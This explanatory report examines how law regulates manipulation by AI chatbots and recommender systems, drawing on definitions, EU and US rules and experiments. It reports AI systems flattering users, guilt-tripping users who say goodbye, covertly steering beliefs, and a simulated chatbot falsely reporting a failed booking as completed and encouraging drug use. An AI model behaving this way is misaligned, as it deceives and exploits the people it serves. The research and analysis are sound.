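# Regulating covert persuasion and manipulation by AI chatbots and recommender systems

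## What counts as manipulation, and which laws apply to it

Consumer protection law is the oldest of several bodies of law that limit how AI chatbots and recommender systems may influence their users. Legislators have since added rules for online platforms, AI systems in general and companion chatbots. All of these laws allow ordinary advertising and advice but restrict influence that exploits or bypasses a person's judgement. They define such influence differently, and the older ones predate messages that are written by machines and tailored to each customer.

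Two cases show what the laws now have to deal with. In the first, a user tells a companion chatbot (one made for continuing, relationship-like conversation) that it is late and they are logging off. The chatbot replies, in words no one at the company wrote, that they are leaving too soon and that it will be lonely without them. The user stays another twenty minutes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) sorted replies of this kind into six types of tactic. In the second case, someone opens a video app most evenings and never states a preference. Over a few weeks, the model behind the feed learns that clips which break off just before the ending keep this viewer watching past midnight, and it puts more of them at the top without anyone at the company choosing them.

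Current chatbots run on large language models. Developers train the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers. The chatbot writes each reply based on the conversation so far. A recommender system usually ranks existing posts, videos, products or adverts rather than writing new content. It estimates how likely a particular user is to click on, watch or buy each item, orders the items accordingly, and uses what the user does next as data for later estimates. The company chooses what the model should learn to increase. A common choice is engagement, measured by things such as clicks, replies, session length or return visits.

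A copywriter writes a fixed advert, somebody approves it, and a regulator who wants to know what consumers saw can ask for a copy. But what a chatbot or feed shows depends on the user, and it comes from a model whose behaviour emerged in training rather than being programmed line by line. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites the legal scholar Lauren Willis's warning that firms personalising in this way may produce more versions than they can monitor, or later recover when required.

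### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Manipulation influences people by getting round or exploiting their judgement, whereas rational persuasion engages it. A chatbot persuades rationally when a user asks whether to fix their mortgage rate and it sets out the figures, recommends an option and gives its reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. The companion's plea fails this test because it contains no information about whether staying up is a good idea and, if it works, it works through guilt.

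Deception is the kind of manipulation that works through a false belief, as when a chatbot tells a lonely user that a human is typing. True statements can also deceive. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you, truthfully, about recent crashes.

Coercion takes away a person's acceptable alternatives but leaves their judgement intact. If a companion app threatened to delete months of conversation unless the user subscribed that night, the user might rationally pay. Nudging changes how choices are presented without removing any of them or changing the economic incentives. One example is autoplay, which starts the next video unless the viewer stops it.

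These categories overlap at the edges. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs, for example, give a smoker no new facts, yet few people would call them manipulative. Writers also disagree about how the categories relate. Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing beliefs or behaviour and treat manipulation as a harmful subset of it, while other writers contrast the two.

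The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), non-binding guidance on the EU's AI Act, describe manipulation as covert "in most cases" and also consider who benefits and whether the person agreed to the influence. On that approach, a system that secretly reads shoppers' emotions to offer them more expensive products at a weak moment is manipulative. A language course that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if it operates transparently and the learner has freely consented, because the learner knows about the method beforehand, even if they cannot perceive it at work.

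### Four features that definitions combine

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, by Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger, sorts existing accounts of manipulation by four features: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It does not try to settle on one definition.

An incentive exists when influencing people would raise the reward the system receives in training. In the video feed, a recommended clip affects the viewer's tastes, mood and habits, these affect later viewing, and later viewing counts as reward. If the company trains the model to maximise total reward over many sessions, the model can increase its reward by changing the viewer. A model rewarded only for the next click has less opportunity to do this, although it may still learn that anger or clickbait gets the click. An incentive does not show that a system acts on it, since too little data or training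 may prevent that. A system can also produce a manipulative output by chance, without any incentive.

Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition does not depend on consciousness or moral status. Requiring intent separates systematic patterns from accidents, such as one manipulative message that a model happens to produce while trying out options at random. But intent is hard to measure, because some proposed tests need access to what the system predicts and values, which an investigator cannot simply read from a language model. A definition that leaves out intent is easier to apply but also covers accidents.

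Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that someone who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents is being persuaded, while someone who knows and does not assent is being coerced. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which applied the same framework to the draft AI Act, accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against tying the two too closely. The companion's plea supports the warning, because the user can see that the chatbot is trying to keep them there and still feel unable to leave. The plea might still count as covert if the company trained the model to prolong conversations and the user doesn't know this. Whether that ignorance is enough depends on what a person must be unaware of (the system's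 existence, its method or its training), and Carroll and colleagues doubt that any answer holds across all contexts.

Showing that a feed caused harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, which is hard to define. The alternative might be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no app at all, and people's tastes and opinions also change for other reasons. Deciding which changes are bad is also a value judgement, often a political one. Akbulut and colleagues help by distinguishing two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done to a person's decision-making itself, which they say every manipulation attempt involves. Outcome harm is the bad result that may follow, such as lost money or damaged health.

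Definitions of manipulation differ in which features they require. Carroll and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Susser and co-authors, who require manipulation to be both intentional and covert, and contrast this with Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need only have an aim and be reckless about the means. A recent definition in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) requires both that the AI system steer the user covertly and that its objective be hidden.

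Legal tests combine these features differently. The AI Act's ban requires significant harm but no proof that anyone intended it. EU consumer law requires only a likely effect on the consumer's decision, not harm. Most US federal and state law on deceptive trading does not require intent either, though Carroll and colleagues note that courts treat it as important evidence when a claimant can prove it. None of the main EU prohibitions makes incentives a separate condition, although they are central to the technical account.

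### The main laws

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act is the provision written most directly for manipulation by AI. The European Commission's guidelines break it into four conditions, all of which must hold, together with a causal requirement that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts as a fifth:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
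2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide as they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person, another person or a group.
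5. A plausible causal link connects the techniques, the distortion and the harm.

The table lists this ban alongside the other main laws. Its row on American states is based on *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), which counted twelve state companion bot laws at the start of September 2026. The row on China describes the draft rules on human-like AI services that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published in December 2025. "GDPR" is the EU's general data protection law.

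| Law | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Must covertness or harm be shown? | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Manipulative techniques as listed above; exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation | Covertness: only for subliminal techniques. Harm: yes, significant and at least reasonably likely | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
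| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) | Traders dealing with consumers | Misleading, aggressive and otherwise unfair practices | Neither; a likely effect on a consumer's transactional decision is enough | In force through national laws |
| Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 25 | Online platforms | Interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially distort free and informed choice | Neither | In force, except for practices the UCPD or GDPR covers |
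| Digital Fairness Act (DFA), Article 10 | Every trader with an online interface | Interfaces likely to deceive, manipulate or materially distort consumers' economic behaviour; a blacklist of designs | Neither | Commission proposal of 11 November 2026 |
| FTC Act, Section 5 (US) | Most businesses | Unfair or deceptive commercial practices | Covertness: no. Harm: substantial injury for unfairness; for deception, a material point likely to mislead reasonable consumers | In force |
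| US state companion-chatbot laws | Chatbot providers; coverage varies | Varies: undisclosed AI; often, manipulating minors to prolong use or create dependence | Mostly neither; the laws specify conduct and safeguards | In force in New York, California and Hawaii; nine more start in 2027 |
| China's rules on human-like AI services | Providers offering such services to the public in China | Emotional manipulation that damages mental health; inducing unreasonable decisions through "emotional traps" | Covertness: no. Harm: for some prohibitions | First published as a draft in December 2025 |

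The laws in two of these rows are changing. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended Article 5 for the first time, but the additions, which apply from 2 December 2026, concern non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The DFA would make a larger change by repealing the UCPD and re-enacting its substance as a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 of the DFA borrows the wording of the DSA's interface rule and extends it beyond platforms to all online traders. Parliament and Council have not yet taken positions, and businesses would have twelve months after adoption before the rules applied.

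A less conspicuous clause in the proposed Digital Fairness Act may matter as much for the companion's plea. Consumer law protects "transactional decisions", and *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal expressly counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. This would codify a reading of the UCPD that has developed over the years. On that reading, consumer law could cover the plea even if the user buys nothing, and without the significant harm that the AI Act requires. Ten of the twelve American state laws give minors extra protection, generally including measures against emotional manipulation, so under those laws the outcome may depend on the user's age.

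The video feed is harder to classify because the selection of clips holds the viewer, while the interface around them may be ordinary. The DSA has separate provisions on recommender systems, which require transparency from platforms and risk assessments from the largest ones. The DFA and the proposed KIDS Act, a companion proposal on children's safety online, would go further by regulating "addictive design". Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) find in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this is the term's first appearance in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text.

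Personalisation also calls into question the standards that consumer law uses. The UCPD's general test is a practice's likely effect on an average consumer, and the FTC's test for deception is whether a practice would mislead a reasonable one. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that the average-consumer test helps much when an AI system tailors its messages to manipulate one individual. Carroll and colleagues report that Willis has the same objection to the reasonable-person test, because a firm can now target its marketing at a specific person at a specific point in their day.

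## How learned models influence people, and how strongly

The companion's plea and the clips that kept the viewer up past midnight both resulted from training that rewards a model for what users do or what they approve of. Feeds and chatbots use different versions of this training, and either version can produce a model that steers users in ways no engineer asked for.

### How a feed learns what to show

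Each time someone opens a video app, the recommender goes through roughly these steps:

1. It gathers candidate clips, often hundreds or more.
2. A model estimates, for each clip, the probability that this viewer will take each of several actions, such as finishing it, liking it or commenting on it.
3. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set and adds up the results: score = Σ w · P(action).
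4. The clips with the highest scores go to the top of the feed.
5. The app records what the viewer does, and the company trains the model further on those records.

Suppose, for illustration, that the formula gives a like a weight of 1, a finished clip 2 and a comment 4. The model predicts that a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a cookery lesson, a 30% chance of finishing it and a 1% chance of commenting, so the lesson scores 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.04 = 0.74. For a clip that breaks off just before the ending, the chances are 4%, 50% and 6%, so it scores 0.04 + 1.00 + 0.24 = 1.28. The second clip ranks higher, although the viewer is less than half as likely to like it.

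This formula has no term for whether the viewer is glad the next morning to have stayed up. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) write that social media platforms rank content mainly by predicted engagement, and they cite earlier findings that sensational, moralising and hostile posts attract more engagement. A model trained on engagement will therefore tend to promote such posts even without any instruction about tone.

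The feed also affects its own training data. What a viewer watches tonight depends partly on habits that last month's feed encouraged, and the company then uses tonight's viewing as evidence of what the viewer likes. This happens even if the company trains the model only to get the next click.

### How a chatbot learns what people approve of

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company turns a text-predicting model into ChatGPT. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then have it write answers to a prompt, rate the answers with a set of reward signals, and adjust the model to make higher-rated answers more likely.

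A common reward signal comes from people who compare two answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a number r that fits those choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the two numbers are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A's number is higher by 2, it predicts that about 88% of raters will choose A. The company combines this signal with others, such as those for safety or correctness, and gives each a weight. The number r measures approval. People may approve of an answer because it is right or because it flatters them, and training strengthens whatever earned the approval.

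On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions in response, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

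The update had added, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It calls this an early assessment and does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone.

The checks before launch did not stop the update. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The company went ahead because people seemed to like the new model in a trial with a small share of users. The trial measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which reflect much the same approval that the training had just raised. OpenAI has since committed to blocking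 launches over such behaviour even when user trials look good.

Five months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced a much more extreme version in simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and retrained it over several rounds on feedback from other language models playing the users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book travel for a user, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. Honest reports of the error earned bad ratings, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a poor idea anyway.

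In a therapy-like setting, the researchers then made only some of the simulated users "gameable", meaning that those users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging things such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

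These results show that the incentive can produce manipulation without a malicious developer, but not how often it does so in practice. The users were simulated, and the background text for each gameable user implied that the person was gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, a clearer cue than many real people would give. Williams and colleagues call one of their four settings unrealistic.

### Goodbyes in companion apps

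The best evidence on this kind of steering in real companion apps comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas and two co-authors. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, which would let an app detect that a user is about to leave. In three sets of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2% and rose with conversation length.

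The team then tested six popular apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, the simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. PolyBuzz replied with a manipulative message in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, never did. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps. It is unclear from the audit whether the messages came from engagement training, a company's instructions or, on some apps, the characters other users had created.

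To measure the effect of such messages, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages after the neutral reply, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages after a hook that promised one more thing before they left. The paper's claim of "up to 14×" more engagement is close to the increase in messages, while time spent chatting rose about sixfold.

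The replies most like the plea in the opening example, which tell users that they are leaving too soon or that the companion needs them, kept people in the conversation for 42 or 43 seconds. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the extra engagement in the experiment, although the plea looks like an appeal to guilt. Curiosity explained why the hook worked. Anger led people to write more messages, often to tell the chatbot off, but not to stay longer. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three quarters of the participants restated that they were leaving, and many still answered politely.

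An extra half-minute or so is much less than the twenty minutes in the example, but the participants had used the chatbot for only a quarter of an hour, and the researchers had told them when to say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues suspected in advance that guilt would matter little in a single short chat, because it usually depends on an established relationship. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might react differently. Another experiment in the series found that the manipulative replies were also bad for the companies, because they made people more inclined to give up the app and speak badly of it.

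### Manipulative wording and changed minds

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest test aimed specifically at manipulation. They recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India to consider a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. A third read one-sided information cards. The rest discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had secretly instructed to move them towards one option. For half of this group, the researchers also told the model to use particular manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. For the other half, they specified no cues and told it not to deceive or invent facts.

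Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after, and could then act on it, partly with their own bonus money. The table shows percentages calculated from the study's counts. The rows on changing sides cover only people who began on the side opposite the one the model or the cards promoted.

| Outcome | Information cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to use manipulative cues |
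|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: offered a donation | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model clearly beat the cards on finance, including when money was at stake. On policy, it changed more minds and won more petition signatures than the cards, but the difference in donations was not statistically significant. On health, it did better than the cards only when told to manipulate, and only in changing people's stated preference. The health cards were unusually persuasive, which may explain part of this pattern. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures.

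The team also used another language model to count manipulative cues in the policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 8.8% of replies when the model was given only the goal, and in 30.3% when the researchers asked it to use cues. The two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they swayed. Conversations were less likely to end in agreement when the model appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on what other people and institutions say. These correlations are exploratory, and the team did not correct them for the number of comparisons, so they do not establish that any particular cue works.

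Even counting the cues is hard. The judge model agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples but matched human labels on only 57% of a set of difficult ones.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap between wording and effect in everyday advice. In their study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o about matters such as loneliness, investing or overwork. The assistant had either a hidden harmful incentive, such as making the user more dependent on it, a hidden benevolent incentive, or no hidden incentive. Each participant rated a related statement before and after the conversation, for example that overworking can improve life outcomes.

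The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the assistant had a hidden harmful incentive. Ratings moved by 15.7 points out of 100 on average, but this overstates the incentive's effect because it counts movement in both directions and includes people whose assistant had no incentive. The median change was close to zero. Everyone gave their second rating straight after the conversation, so the study did not measure whether the change lasted. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* later used the same method to test warnings during the conversation as a defence, and they cut the shift by 78%.

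The researchers then ran the conversations through four existing methods for detecting manipulative or deceptive language. Of the resulting scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with how far people's beliefs moved, and that correlation was weak, at 0.14. Language models that read the whole conversation and guessed the participant's final rating did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46, but their guesses were still off by 14 to 17 points on average, compared with 15.7 points for guessing that nobody would change. For now, a transcript is a poor guide to whether a particular person changed their mind.

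### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Studies of political persuasion have much larger samples and separate the possible causes better. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. They then measured participants' agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared it with that of people who had no such conversation.

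GPT-4o changed people's views 41% more by talking with them than by showing them a 200-word persuasive message. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

Personalisation mattered much less. Giving the model the participant's opinions, and in some versions their age, politics and other details, added 0.43 points on average. This is relevant to the worry that personalisation will defeat legal tests built around an average consumer, but doesn't settle the matter. Akbulut and colleagues point out that other researchers have found messages matched to a person's psychological profile significantly more persuasive, possibly because they personalised them differently. A chatbot also adapts to what the user has just said, with or without a profile.

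Bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o, presumably of equal size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also built a reward model that predicted how much each possible reply would change the user's mind, and had the chatbot choose the best of at least 12 candidates at every turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. The method is similar to the chatbot training described earlier, but it rewards belief change instead of approval, and someone with modest resources could copy it.

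Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies that models were prompted to use. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. The other strategies included storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values, and the moral appeals did worse than the plain instruction. Strategies that made more checkable claims were generally more persuasive. When prompted to use facts and evidence, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims in a conversation, and conversations lasted about nine minutes on average.

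The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the prompts and training methods that made the models more persuasive also made them systematically less accurate. A conversation with such a model can look like rational persuasion even when some of its evidence is false, and few users could check 25 claims as they went along.

Newer models persuade better than skilled people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested systems including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in four experiments with 6,923 participants. The models moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and stood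 to win up to £1,000.

The AI still outperformed the debaters after they had been coached with it, but it did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. In the first experiment, the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much information it can deliver, and there was no sign that it had a special ability to sway people's emotions.

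The last experiment measured real donations. The AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. This partly addresses the objection that persuasion experiments only record what people say they believe.

The rest of that objection still has merit. Most participants in these chatbot studies were paid to have one conversation lasting a few minutes and reported their views right afterward. None of the studies followed people through months of daily use, recorded what they bought in an ordinary shop or checked how they voted. Averages can also hide effects on a vulnerable minority. If a chatbot harmed only 2% of its users, as in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a study of 1,000 people would include about 20 such users.

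### Experiments on real feeds

Researchers have studied feeds for longer than chatbots, and have done so on the platforms themselves, mostly by changing the ranking and surveying users afterwards. The large early experiments took place during the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. Related experiments removed reshared posts or reduced content from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

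Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed did not change users' political views, just as in the Meta study, but switching the other way did. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 25% of those switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switch also moved users 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index of views on policy and current events.

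The asymmetry seems to come from the accounts people follow. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts, and users who saw them began to follow conservative activists. They kept following those accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so it still influenced what they saw in the chronological feed. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss effects the algorithm has already had.

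The positive result comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed beforehand, a minority who may differ from other users. Party identification, hostility between parties and wellbeing did not change in either direction. The experiment does not show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. An earlier study found a similar tilt on Twitter in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought it.

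Other researchers have tested rankings of their own. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts down X users' feeds for ten days, which narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings across Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 users over six months around the 2024 US election. Two promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity or compassion, and one of these also pushed down insults and outrage. Two more replaced political posts with ones that challenged party stereotypes or were likely to appeal to both sides. The fifth added news from reliable sources.

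Together, the new rankings reduced hostility between parties by 0.03 standard deviations, or about 1.5 degrees on the same scale. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing, news knowledge or support for political violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Daily use fell by about 20 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by about 19 seconds on X.

Those are very small changes for six months, though the extension worked only on desktop computers and many participants dropped out before the final survey. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its own ranking, because the change would also reach phones and give people a reason to write different posts.

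## When influence counts as hidden, and whether disclosure cures it

Akbulut and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both had people talk to an assistant whose goal the researchers had concealed. A notice that the assistant was an AI would have told those people nothing about the goal. Laws that rely on disclosure run into the same difficulty, because a person can fail to notice four different things about an attempt to influence them:

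- The speaker is hidden when someone takes a machine for a human being.
- The interest is hidden when someone does not know who paid for a message, or what the company behind it wants from them.
- The technique is hidden when someone does not notice the method, such as a feed's preference for clips that break off before the ending.
- The effect is hidden when someone does not notice that the method is changing what they think or do.

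One of these can be hidden while the others are visible. The user of the companion app can see the speaker and the plea, but perhaps not the company's interest in longer conversations. The viewer of the video app has no speaker to mistake for a human and knows roughly that the company profits from viewing, but doesn't notice the technique or, until they check the time, its effect.

### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

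*Online Manipulation* (2019), by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, makes the best-known argument that manipulation must be hidden. It defines manipulation as covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. When someone persuades or coerces you, the paper argues, you can see what is happening and you still make the decision yourself. A manipulator takes over part of the deciding. That works only while you don't notice, because once you do, you can allow for the influence as you would for any other fact about your situation. This would explain why people who discover that they have been manipulated tend to feel played rather than forced.

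The three authors think digital technology makes hidden influence easier because companies hold data that reveal people's weak points, and because people stop paying attention to devices they use all day. A viewer, for example, watches the clips without noticing the system that chose them.

The usual objection is that some manipulation is open. Robert Noggle's *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on the ethics of manipulation gives guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure as examples. Suppose a man tells his sister that their mother will be heartbroken if she spends Christmas elsewhere. The sister knows what he is doing, resents it, and goes home anyway. Most people would call that manipulative, and the companion's plea looks very similar.

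Defenders of the hidden-influence account have two replies. The first is that something usually remains hidden even here, since the brother may be exaggerating their mother's feelings or may want company for himself. The second is that if nothing is hidden, the brother isn't manipulating. He is persuading if the mother's feelings are a good reason to go, and mildly coercing if he is simply making refusal unpleasant. The second reply preserves the definition, but it does little for a user who can't bring themselves to close the app. A law that banned only covert influence would still not cover the plea, however it is classified.

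Noggle's own proposal better explains what disclosure could do. He argues that trickery and pressure are both manipulative because they lead people into mistakes. Trickery gives someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement. Information is a natural remedy for a faulty belief but a much weaker one for pressure, because the sister already has all the information she needs.

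The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation need not be hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, he says manipulators choose a means of influence because it works and do not care whether it helps the other person see reasons. This account fits a model trained on engagement fairly well, since the training rewards whatever holds attention. But it may be too broad, because it also seems to cover many advertising jingles, which few legislators want to ban.

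### The techniques that Article 5 covers

EU legislators began close to the hidden-influence account and then moved away from it. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act would have banned only harmful subliminal techniques. As the Future of Privacy Forum recounts, the European Parliament's amendments added purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques to Article 5(1)(a). A system that uses any one of the three meets this part of the test.

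Subliminal techniques operate beyond a person's consciousness. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban give the familiar examples of images flashed too quickly to register and words masked by other sounds. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that EU broadcasting law already bans subliminal techniques in commercial communications. But the Commission's list also includes techniques that don't have to be too faint or too fast to perceive. One is misdirection, which draws attention to one thing so that people overlook another. Another is altering people's sense of time in a way that makes them impatient and dependent.

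The list therefore leaves "subliminal" with two possible meanings. It could cover only stimuli that people don't notice, or it could cover any case where they are unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects. The Commission's general description of the category is close to the wider reading, which would make almost any personalised feed subliminal, because few viewers know how the ranking works. Denemark's *Regulating the Unseen* (2025) also takes a wide view, treating deepfakes, psychological microtargeting and bots that fake popularity as subliminal methods of disinformation. Faked popularity seems to fit better under deception, since users see the numbers and draw a false conclusion from them. The Commission also says that authorities should interpret the Act's prohibitions narrowly because they carry its highest fines, which favours the narrower reading.

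Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to undermine a person's free choice, or objectively aim to do so. (A later section discusses what "purposefully" means when no person intended the manipulation.) They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation. The Commission gives two examples, both of which users could easily notice: background sound or images that make users anxious, and persuasive messages tailored to an individual using their personal data.

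Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. The Commission's clearest example is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. A hallucination, which is a false statement the model produces without anyone intending it, may not count as deceptive if the provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health.

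Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, addresses the sister's problem directly by extending the ban to techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. The Commission describes the ban's aim as protecting autonomy and free choice, and a person who notices a technique but can't resist it has lost some of both. Noticing it would be enough only if the ban aimed just to keep people informed. A recital cannot add a new prohibition, but it guides how courts read "manipulative", a word that does not itself require secrecy.

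It is much less clear how anyone would prove that a person could not resist. In the farewell experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, many people answered the chatbot's plea but left within a minute, so they were able to resist. Someone who stays for hours every night may be unable to resist, or may just enjoy the company.

### A flashed image, a flattering chatbot and a feed tuned to mood

If a shopping assistant flashes a product's picture for a few milliseconds during a video, the technique is subliminal on either reading. This case matters least in practice, because a chatbot can influence people through conversation without hidden images. The experiments in the previous section influenced people with text they could read at their own pace.

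Flattery by a chatbot is harder to classify. It isn't subliminal in the narrow sense, because the user can read every compliment. Some of it will be deceptive, for instance when the chatbot calls a hopeless business plan brilliant and the user then invests in it. Flattery may also count as manipulation. Less than three months before OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o, the European Commission wrote that a system may learn manipulative techniques, whatever the provider intends, because training on human feedback can be "gamed" through them. Models learn to flatter in much the same way.

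Providers can rely on two exceptions. The Commission does not count manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the company has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It also treats appeals to emotion as lawful persuasion when the system gives accurate information and explains its objectives and functioning. A warm, encouraging AI tutor whose praise is accurate would probably count as lawful persuasion. A model that has learned to praise everything would have trouble meeting the accuracy requirement, and few chatbots explain to users that they were rewarded in training for winning approval.

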